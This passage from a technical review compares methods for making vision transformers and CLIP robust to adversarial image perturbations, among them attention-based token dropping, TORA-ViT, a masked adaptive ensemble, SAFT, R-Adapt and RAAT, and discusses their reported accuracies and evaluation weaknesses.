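Croce and Hein's experiments with adversarial patches suggest that adversarial training can make a classifier depend on recognisable parts of the object even without self-attention. They placed a patch of 16 by 16 pixels at every position on a grid and optimised its contents to fool the classifier. Against adversarially trained networks, the patch did the most damage when it covered features typical of the class, a pattern they didn't see with ordinary networks. The robust networks included a ResNet-50, which has no self-attention.

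*PatchGuard* (2025) reports that attention spread over more tokens after adversarial training in a transformer that finds abnormal regions in images, a different task from classification. On a collection of brain scans, the images with the widest attention also lost the least accuracy under a PGD attack, both in the ordinary network and in the adversarially trained one. But those images may have been easier for other reasons, such as the size of the abnormal region.

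Both sets of results suggest that attention is broader than in an ordinary network but still selective, which does not exactly match either of the theory's first two regimes. A real object covers many patches, so attention can spread out and still stay on the object, whereas with a single signal patch any spreading puts weight on noise.

### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, examined the internals of a ViT-B/16 before and after fine-tuning. They altered 10,000 ImageNet photographs with either Gaussian blur, a low-frequency corruption, or Gaussian noise, a high-frequency one. Neither depends on the network's gradients, so the title uses "adversarial" more loosely than the theory does, and the study can't show how attention responds to PGD training.

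Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Fine-tuning on either blur or noise hardly changed accuracy on the other. Clean accuracy also stayed almost the same in both cases, unlike in most adversarial training.

Gao and colleagues computed the entropy of the attention weights in each layer, which rises as attention spreads out, for an image and its corrupted copy. The difference in entropy between the two was largest in the original network, and fine-tuning on blur reduced it. Fine-tuning on noise had a smaller effect, mainly in layers 2 to 5. Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on blur helps the network focus on specific patches, but they also describe the original network's attention on blurred images as the more concentrated. The safer conclusion is that fine-tuning made the spread of attention more similar on blurred and sharp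 images.

The features changed less than the attention did. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the features of each image with those of its blurred copy, and the distribution of similarities was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned networks reached the correct label in an earlier layer, so they may have learned to use existing features sooner instead of learning new ones.

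### Dropping patches that receive little attention

Attention can also make adversarial training cheaper. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, used it to decide which patches to leave out during training. In each layer, their method does the following:

1. It computes how much attention each token receives, by adding up the weights that all tokens give it and averaging over the heads:

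$$s_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

2. It keeps the class token and the 90% of patch tokens with the highest totals.
3. It passes only these tokens to the next layer.

Repeated cuts leave the last layer of a 12-layer transformer with about 60 of 196 tokens (31%) to process and save more than 40% of the computation. The network uses all its tokens at test time, so an attacker is attacking an ordinary transformer. This avoids the problem with the Foveated Dynamic Transformer, whose yes-or-no selection at test time may hide useful gradients from the attacker.

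Wu and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack from a random starting point. They compared their method with full training and with training that randomly discarded 40% of the patches at the start. These are two of their networks at a budget of 4/255, with robust accuracy measured by 100-step PGD:

| Network | Patches dropped in training | Clean | Robust | Training time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
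| ViT-Small | none | 66.92% | 33.82% | 47 hours |
| ViT-Small | at random | 60.18% | 28.91% | 33 hours |
| ViT-Small | by attention | 66.10% | 33.40% | 32 hours |
| ViT-Base | none | 65.18% | 33.39% | 86 hours |
| ViT-Base | at random | 61.16% | 30.01% | 55 hours |
| ViT-Base | by attention | 67.93% | 34.78% | 56 hours |

In the nine transformers Wu and colleagues tested at this budget, dropping by attention changed clean accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.8 points and robust accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.3 points. Random dropping lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 10 points. The result for ViT-Base also held under Square Attack and two step-adjusting versions of PGD, though they don't report results for the full AutoAttack.

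In their example images, the dropped patches were mostly in the background. If adversarial training had made attention uniform, the totals would have been nearly equal and couldn't have distinguished the background from the rest of the image. The method's success is therefore some evidence that attention remains informative at 4/255.

However, the comparison with random dropping doesn't isolate the effect of choosing patches by attention. Random dropping removed 40% of the image before the first layer, while the attention method removed tokens gradually, after they had already passed information to other tokens. A fairer test would drop random tokens gradually, at the same rate.

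The gains for ViT-Base may also come from more stable training. When Wu and colleagues used single-step adversarial training without dropping, accuracy sometimes collapsed to zero, and some larger transformers ended up less robust than smaller ones. Random dropping also stabilised training, but it lowered final accuracy. The two largest improvements were in ViT-Base and LeViT-384, the largest networks in their families, which fits this explanation.

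### Weakening early attacks on attention

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, changed how the training attack uses attention. Because each block adds the attention layer's output to a token's existing content, the gradient has two routes back to the image, one through attention and one through the shortcut. Attention random dropping sometimes blocks the route through attention:

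$$\frac{\partial z'_i}{\partial z_{i-1}} = 1 + u_i\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial z_{i-1}}$$

Here z_{i−1} is the input to block i, A_i is the output of its attention layer, and z′ᵢ is their sum. The 1 comes from the shortcut. The switch uᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. When uᵢ is 0, the attack has no gradient for redirecting attention in that block, although the network still uses attention to classify the image.

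The probability p falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 5 to 20 epochs, and training then continues as ordinary adversarial training. The earliest attacks are therefore very weak. In a transformer that predicts the label from its class token, blocking every attention layer would leave the attack with no gradient, because information from the image reaches that token only through attention.

Mo and colleagues also tried perturbation random masking, which removes the perturbation from randomly chosen patches and follows the same schedule. They started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, trained them for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

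| Network | Standard adversarial training | With attention dropping | With perturbation masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B | 83.16% / 49.06% | 84.21% / 49.65% | 84.31% / 50.01% |
| DeiT-S | 81.43% / 47.40% | 81.76% / 47.55% | 83.02% / 48.27% |
| ConViT-B | 61.54% / 34.21% | 85.36% / 49.16% | 85.48% / 49.28% |
| Swin-S | 79.34% / 44.88% | 82.07% / 46.04% | 84.24% / 46.01% |
| Swin-B | 83.36% / 46.89% | 81.24% / 44.38% | 84.07% / 47.25% |

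Attention dropping raised both clean and robust accuracy in four of these networks and lowered both in Swin-B. Its effect on ViT-B was small, at 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Mo and colleagues chose one of four warm-up lengths separately for each network and method, which could account for some of the smaller gains.

The improvement in ConViT-B was large because standard adversarial training had trained the network badly. ConViT's attention starts out imitating a convolution, so each patch mostly attends to its neighbours. Full-strength attacks from the first epoch apparently kept the network from learning well. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' theory, in which large perturbations stop attention from developing, but Mo and colleagues didn't measure attention during training.

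Perturbation masking rescued ConViT-B as well as attention dropping did, even though it doesn't treat attention differently from the rest of the network. In the other networks, it gave higher clean accuracy than attention dropping and about the same or higher robust accuracy. Both methods most likely work because they start with weak attacks. Gradually raising the perturbation budget from zero would test whether blocking the gradient through attention adds anything.

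Mo and colleagues also tested attention dropping on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet whose images are larger than CIFAR-10's. It raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 93.4% to 94.8% and its robust accuracy from 67.0% to 68.2%. This time it helped Swin-B too, raising clean accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% and robust accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%. All these accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of about 500 images, so a gain of 1.2 points would be only six images.

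## Which methods keep more clean accuracy in robust vision transformers?

Dropping patches or weakening early attacks changes how a vision transformer is trained but not its architecture. Other methods try to keep clean accuracy by changing which features the network uses, which weights are trained or which targets it learns. TORA-ViT and the masked adaptive ensemble compute separate features for accuracy and for robustness, then mix them. Sparse fine-tuning and R-Adapt leave most or all of a pre-trained network's weights unchanged. Robust Alignment uses a target that can vary with the image alongside the usual fixed label.

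### TORA-ViT: two adapters and a gate

*Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers* (Li and Xu, 2023) adds two adapters to every block of a pre-trained vision transformer. Adapters are small modules that are trained while the network's own weights stay fixed. Li and Xu reasoned that the most predictive features are often fragile and the robust ones less predictive, so one adapter learns features for clean accuracy, the other learns features for robustness, and a gate mixes them.

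In each block, the pre-trained layers produce token features z. The accuracy adapter turns these into features a, and the robustness adapter turns them into features r. The gate computes a query from each token in z and compares it with keys from a and r, which gives two scores for every pair of tokens m and n. A softmax over the two scores sets the weights:

$$g^{A}_{mn} = \frac{e^{s^{A}_{mn}}}{e^{s^{A}_{mn}} + e^{s^{R}_{mn}}}, \qquad g^{R}_{mn} = 1 - g^{A}_{mn}$$

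Scores of 2 for the accuracy adapter and 0 for the robustness adapter would give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The block then adds the normalised mixture to z.

This softmax runs over the two adapters, not over positions as in ordinary self-attention. The gate can shift weight between the two versions of a patch's features, but it can't leave the patch out.

Training takes nine epochs on ImageNet. For the first six, the two adapters take turns: the accuracy adapter learns from clean images and the robustness adapter from FGSM examples, and the gate learns alongside both. For the last three, the adapters stay fixed and only the gate learns, using the loss

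$$\lambda\, L_{\text{robust}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{clean}}$$

A higher λ puts more weight on attacked images. Li and Xu, in *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers (Supplementary Material)*, report these results for the small model, alongside RVT-S, a transformer whose blocks other researchers had redesigned for robustness:

| Network | λ | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps |
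|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RVT-S | – | 81.9% | 51.8% | 28.2% |
| TORA-ViT, small | 0.1 | 83.6% | 48.1% | 22.5% |
| TORA-ViT, small | 0.5 | 82.1% | 54.2% | 37.8% |
| TORA-ViT, small | 0.9 | 78.6% | 73.3% | 56.6% |

The attacks used a budget of only 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, and each PGD step changed a pixel value by 0.5/255. The 56.6% therefore isn't comparable to the roughly 60% that the best networks on RobustBench reach at 4/255 under AutoAttack.

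As λ increased, PGD accuracy rose less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised PGD accuracy by 15.3, or about ten points gained for each point lost. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised PGD accuracy by 18.8, or about five points gained for each point lost.

### Is TORA-ViT's curve higher than its rivals'?

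At λ = 0.5, the small TORA-ViT was more accurate than RVT-S on both clean and attacked images, so it did not simply trade one kind of accuracy for the other. But RVT-S is a weak baseline because it had no adversarial training, while TORA-ViT trained on FGSM examples with the same perturbation budget as the test. The pre-trained weights may also have helped TORA-ViT's clean accuracy. Li and Xu report no PGD results for a conventionally adversarially trained transformer.

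Their comparison of ways to adapt the same frozen ViT-B/16 is fairer. AdapterFusion, a method from language processing, also mixes two adapters with attention, but in a simpler way. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the same PGD attack:

| Trainable parts | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Output layer only | 80.2% / 15.5% | 79.0% / 16.3% |
| One adapter per block | 82.5% / 15.1% | 72.3% / 30.1% |
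| AdapterFusion | 82.2% / 22.6% | 79.5% / 55.3% |
| TORA-ViT | 84.1% / 23.3% | 80.3% / 57.5% |

TORA-ViT was more accurate than AdapterFusion on both clean and adversarial images at both settings. The two networks have the same number of parameters and differ by about 4% in computation, so the way TORA-ViT mixes features probably raised accuracy on both by one or two points. The much larger gain over a single adapter is harder to interpret, because one adapter per block adds about 0.2 million parameters to the version that trains only the output layer, while two adapters and a gate add 23 million.

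A further test varied only how the gate applies its softmax. At λ = 0.5, Li and Xu's version, which chooses between adapters for each pair of tokens, reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 38.0% under PGD. One alternative reached 81.6% clean and 37.1% under PGD, and the other reached 77.9% and 23.9%. Li and Xu's version improved on the better alternative mainly in clean accuracy.

All of these robustness figures may be too high because they come from PGD with only five steps. At λ = 0.9, the small model's accuracy fell from 73.3% under one step to 56.6% under five. Li and Xu didn't test whether more steps would lower it further, and they didn't use AutoAttack.

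### What the gate attends to

In Li and Xu's example images, the accuracy adapter has high weights on the surroundings and the robustness adapter has high weights on the object. Part of this contrast follows from the design, since the two weights for each pair of tokens add up to 1 and a high weight for one adapter means a low weight for the other. The images are informative because they show which adapter the gate weights more heavily on the object.

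That preference fits Xiao and colleagues' finding, from swapping backgrounds, that the background helps a classifier on ordinary photographs. It also suggests that a network could use localisation to take fragile features from the background when clean accuracy matters and rely more on the object when robustness matters, instead of ignoring the background. But Li and Xu show only a few images, and they didn't measure accuracy with the gate forced to use one adapter on the object and the other on the background.

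The adapters' specialisation is also modest at the network's output. TORA-ViT has one output layer for accuracy and one for robustness, and averages their predictions. In the larger model at λ = 0.5, the accuracy output was right on 83.4% of clean images and the robustness output on 83.0%. Under PGD attack, the figures were 36.6% and 39.8%.

Greater robustness to attacks didn't make the larger model more accurate on unusual photographs. Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, its accuracy under PGD attacks rose by 19.5 points, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of objects in unusual contexts or orientations, fell from 39.2% to 22.2%.

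### The masked adaptive ensemble: a detector and two encoders

TORA-ViT's gate has no explicit estimate of whether an image has been attacked. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds a detector to make that estimate. The network has two encoders, transformers that turn patches into features, with one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial examples. The detector, a third and smaller transformer, estimates the probability p that the image is clean.

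The network also hides a random 45% of the patches from each encoder, so that some of the perturbation never reaches it. It then combines the two sets of features at each patch i:

$$\hat z_i = \frac{p\,v^{C}_i\,z^{C}_i + (1-p)\,v^{R}_i\,z^{R}_i}{p\,v^{C}_i + (1-p)\,v^{R}_i}$$

Here z^C and z^R are the features from the clean and robust encoders, and each encoder's v is 1 if it received the patch and 0 if it didn't. If neither encoder received the patch, the result is zero. If both did and p is 0.9, the mixture is 90% clean features and 10% robust ones.

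The formula lets the detector control the mix of features only for patches that both encoders receive. If only the clean encoder received a patch, p cancels out and all the patch's features come from that encoder, even when the detector is almost certain of an attack. With two independent masks, about 30% of patches use both encoders in the proportions set by p, about 25% use only the clean encoder, about 25% use only the robust encoder, and about 20% have no features.

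The detector uses guided backpropagation, a technique for showing which pixels influence a network's output. Lin and colleagues noticed that perturbations too faint to see in an image stood out after this processing. Their detector therefore takes both versions of the image as input and uses the processed one to adjust its attention scores.

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 90.3% clean accuracy and 45.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255. (The 49.8% in the paper's abstract is for 4/255.) The best competing model that Lin and colleagues trained, a ViT-Base with a method called LAS-AWP, reached 86.8% and 44.0%. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble scored 3.4 points higher than that model on clean images and 3.5 points higher under AutoAttack. The ensemble also has fewer parameters, 54.0 million compared with 85.6 million.

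The detector improves both clean and robust accuracy. When Lin and colleagues replaced its estimate with a plain average of the two encoders, clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 81.9%. Accuracy under A³, an attack that adapts its settings automatically, fell from 44.5% to 38.9%.

### What if the attacker also targets the detector?

An attacker who knows about the detector has an extra option: make the attacked image look clean, so that the network relies mostly on the encoder that never learned to resist attacks. A joint attack would maximise

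$$L(f(x+\delta),\,y) + c\,\log p(x+\delta)$$

where c sets how much effort goes into raising the detector's estimate p. An ordinary gradient attack on the whole network might find the same weakness, but only if its gradient passes correctly through the detector, including the guided backpropagation. That step changes the usual rules for computing gradients, so an attack could easily miss the route.

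Lin and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy at 8/255 as 45.3% under AutoAttack, and 44.5% and 44.7% under two automated attacks, A³ and PF-A³. They call all three adaptive, but AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and they describe no attack designed to fool the detector and the classifier together. They also don't describe averaging the gradient over many random masks, which an attacker would need to do if the network still hides patches at test time.

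Lin and colleagues tested the detector separately. It had 96.4% accuracy against AutoAttack at 2/255 and 99.4% at 4/255, but they report no result at 8/255, the budget used in the main comparison. They also don't say whether the attacks in these tests targeted the detector's estimate or only the classifier's label. If the attacks targeted only the label, the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker trying to fool both. They cite a 2022 result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them.

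Judging by the plain-average experiment, accuracy might fall to about 39% if an attacker could only make the detector uninformative, with p near 0.5. If the attacker could push p close to 1, the model would rely mostly on the clean encoder, and accuracy could fall much further.

The results also warrant caution because they depend so little on the perturbation budget. Doubling it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 4.5 points for the ensemble and 3.6 for the ordinary adversarially trained ViT-Base. The residual network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* lost 13.7 points when its budget rose by the same amount, from 8/255 to 12/255. Because the ensemble's baselines show the same pattern as the ensemble, the cause may lie in the evaluation.

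MixedNUTS blends the outputs of two classifiers without a detector, and has far higher robust accuracy than Lin and colleagues' masked ensemble. But its classifiers are much stronger than the ensemble's encoders, so the gap doesn't show which way of mixing is better.

### Sparse fine-tuning: training 5% of the weights

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by disturbing what a pre-trained network has learned, training fewer weights might preserve more of that knowledge. LoRA, a common way to do this, keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a LoRA update of rank 32 has 49,152 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. However, LoRA can only make low-rank updates, which may not suit adversarial training.

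SAFT, the sparse fine-tuning method of Wang and colleagues, instead trains a selected few of the original weights, with no restriction on how they change. It first runs one epoch of adversarial training and gives each weight θᵢ a score:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\right]$$

SAFT scores each weight by how strongly changing it would affect the loss on attacked images, then trains the 5% of weights with the highest scores and freezes the rest. In a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total score over the course of training.

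Clean and robust accuracy both depend heavily on which weights are trained. Training the weights SAFT selects gave 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while training a random 5% of weights gave 52.32% and 11.92%. Training weights selected by their gradients on clean images gave 54.33% and 25.36%, even though about 31% of them were also in SAFT's selection.

SAFT doesn't keep more clean accuracy than training every weight, though. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 second:

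| Network | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |

SAFT was better than LoRA in every row. Compared with full training, SAFT's clean accuracy on ViT-B was 2.5 points lower and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.45 points higher. On the other two networks, it was worse than full training on both measures. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, also did worse than SAFT on ViT-B, with 80.16% clean accuracy and 40.29% under AutoAttack.

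Before adversarial training, the ViT-B had 96.26% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this by 11.2 points when it changed all the weights and by 13.7 points when it changed fewer than 4% of them. This is evidence against the idea that clean accuracy falls because adversarial training changes too many weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that freezing most of the weights left the network less able to fit clean images.

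Changing the training loss moved the fully trained network's clean accuracy by about ten points, compared with at most a few points for changing which weights to train. With the TRADES loss, SAFT reached 87.00% clean accuracy and 41.04% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher than with standard adversarial training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.6 points lower. Full training with TRADES gave almost the same result, at 86.24% and 41.38%. With MART, a loss that gives extra weight to misclassified images, full training reached 75.91% clean accuracy and 44.73% under AutoAttack.

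SAFT's practical benefit is lower memory use. It reduced peak memory use on ViT-B from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but each training step took as long as in full training because the method still computes every gradient.

### R-Adapt: a filter and a fixed attention output

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, went further and froze every weight of CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and short texts as vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. It can classify images into new sets of classes without further training.

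FARE is a version of CLIP that was adversarially fine-tuned using only ImageNet. Its clean accuracy averaged 56.2% across 16 image datasets, compared with 69.8% for ordinary CLIP. Part of this loss may occur because fine-tuning overwrites what CLIP had learned about other kinds of images, and a method that freezes CLIP's weights can avoid that part.

Nie and colleagues first looked for the layers that make FARE robust. They replaced CLIP's layers with FARE's one at a time, starting from the input, and tested the hybrids on Caltech-256 under AutoAttack at 4/255. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into tokens raised accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention layer raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little. On a flower photograph dataset, replacing more layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

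In FARE, the token layer had become less sensitive to fine detail, and the first attention layer's output had come to depend very little on the image. That layer's output for a plain white picture had an average similarity of 0.95 to its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' theory that adversarial training can keep attention from depending on the image, but in FARE the change was concentrated at the start of the network.

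R-Adapt imitates both changes. It blurs the image slightly with a filter that removes the finest detail, then alters the output h of the first attention layer:

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

A is the anchor, a set of numbers that is the same for every image. In one version, the anchor comes from passing a white image through an adversarially trained model, and β is 0, so the first attention layer has no influence and information from the image reaches the next layer only through the shortcut. In the most accurate version, R-Adapt+, the anchor is trained on 2,000 attacked images, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

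R-Adapt+ kept an average clean accuracy of 67.0%, which is 10.8 points higher than FARE and only 2.8 points lower than ordinary CLIP. These differences don't depend on the strength of any attack, because clean accuracy is measured on unattacked images.

### How robust is R-Adapt?

The evidence for R-Adapt's robustness is much weaker. Nie and colleagues report an average of 57.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 52.8% for FARE. But they give the same 57.2% for AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD alone, and they list its other attacks separately. The full AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if it survives all of them. Their ordinary PGD attack was more effective against R-Adapt+, reducing it to 53.5%, compared with 53.7% for FARE, so on that evidence the two were about equally robust.

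The training-free version of R-Adapt kept 39.2% accuracy under PGD and 48.4% under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack. The AutoAttack attack is a version of PGD that is normally at least as strong as the ordinary one, as it was against FARE, so here it apparently failed on many images that have adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

The attacks also seem weak against the conventional defences. TeCoA, another adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, lost only 1.4 points at 4/255, falling from 49.6% on clean images to 48.2%. Swin-L, one of the most robust networks on ImageNet, loses about 19 points at that budget. R-Adapt+ reportedly reaches 64.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet itself after training only an anchor on 2,000 images, which is higher than the 59.68% of the leading RobustBench entry. This result needs independent confirmation.

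An attack designed for R-Adapt could use broad, low-frequency patterns, which pass through its filter. Shao and colleagues found that a vision transformer lost its advantage over a ResNet when only the low frequencies of a perturbation remained. The filter may therefore block the perturbations that transformers already resist best.

### Robust Alignment: targets that change with the image

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to assign full confidence to the correct label for an image and all its attacked copies. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues argue that this is too strict. In their view, the label should stay the same within the attack budget, but the network's features and confidence can reasonably change as the image does.

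Their method, RAAT, combines two changes to training. The first is the weaker perturbation for images near a decision boundary, which had raised clean accuracy at almost no cost in robustness. The second is a new loss term. Training makes two randomly altered copies of each image, ẋ and ẍ, attacks both to get ẋ′ and ẍ′, and blends the attacked copies. The prediction for the blend should match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked copies:

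$$f\big(\lambda \dot x' + (1-\lambda)\,\ddot x'\big) \approx \lambda f(\dot x) + (1-\lambda) f(\ddot x)$$

If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.6 for the other, and λ is 0.5, the target for the blended image is 0.75. The term trains the network to change its predictions steadily between similar images, without sudden jumps that an attacker could use.

RAAT slightly improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training, and 83.69% and 47.94% with RAAT. On WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy barely changed, from 87.49% to 87.54%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.96% to 51.76%. On ResNet-18, RAAT beat Cons-AT, an earlier method with a similar loss term, by only 0.27 and 0.22 points, about the size of the variation between training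 runs.

Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training method, on a PreActResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%. They rank this version first by the average of the two accuracies. One competing method had 84.06% clean accuracy and 49.82% under AutoAttack, so a user who cares more about clean images might prefer it.

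All these networks are convolutional. RAAT's loss doesn't require convolution, but its gains may not carry over to vision transformers, which Bai and colleagues found respond differently to training settings.

### Which results can share a table?

Lin and colleagues' ensemble, SAFT and RAAT all have results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The table also includes the adversarially trained baselines from the same papers:

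| Source | Network and method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lin and colleagues | ViT-Base, standard adversarial training | 83.7% | 41.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Masked adaptive ensemble | 90.3% | 45.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B, standard adversarial training | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B, SAFT with TRADES | 87.00% | 41.04% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, standard adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
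| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, RAAT | 87.54% | 51.76% |

TORA-ViT doesn't belong in this table because its tests differed from R-Adapt's. TORA-ViT was tested on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and five-step PGD, while R-Adapt was tested on 16 datasets with a budget of 4/255 and the AutoAttack components run separately.

Even the matching rows are hard to rank. The masked ensemble has the highest clean accuracy, but its AutoAttack result is the least certain because the method uses random masks and a detector. SAFT started from ImageNet weights, and RAAT used a different kind of network.

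The transformer baselines are also weak. Under AutoAttack, Mo and colleagues' ViT-B with standard adversarial training was almost eight points more robust than either baseline and nearly four points more robust than the masked ensemble. Some of the improvements over the baselines might disappear if the baselines were trained with better settings.

On CIFAR-10, extra data and longer training have so far kept more clean accuracy in robust vision transformers than mixing features or restricting which weights change. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, trained for much longer and with generated images, beat the masked ensemble by 4 percentage points on clean images and 26 under AutoAttack. It needed much more computation, so SAFT could still suit someone with a single graphics card.
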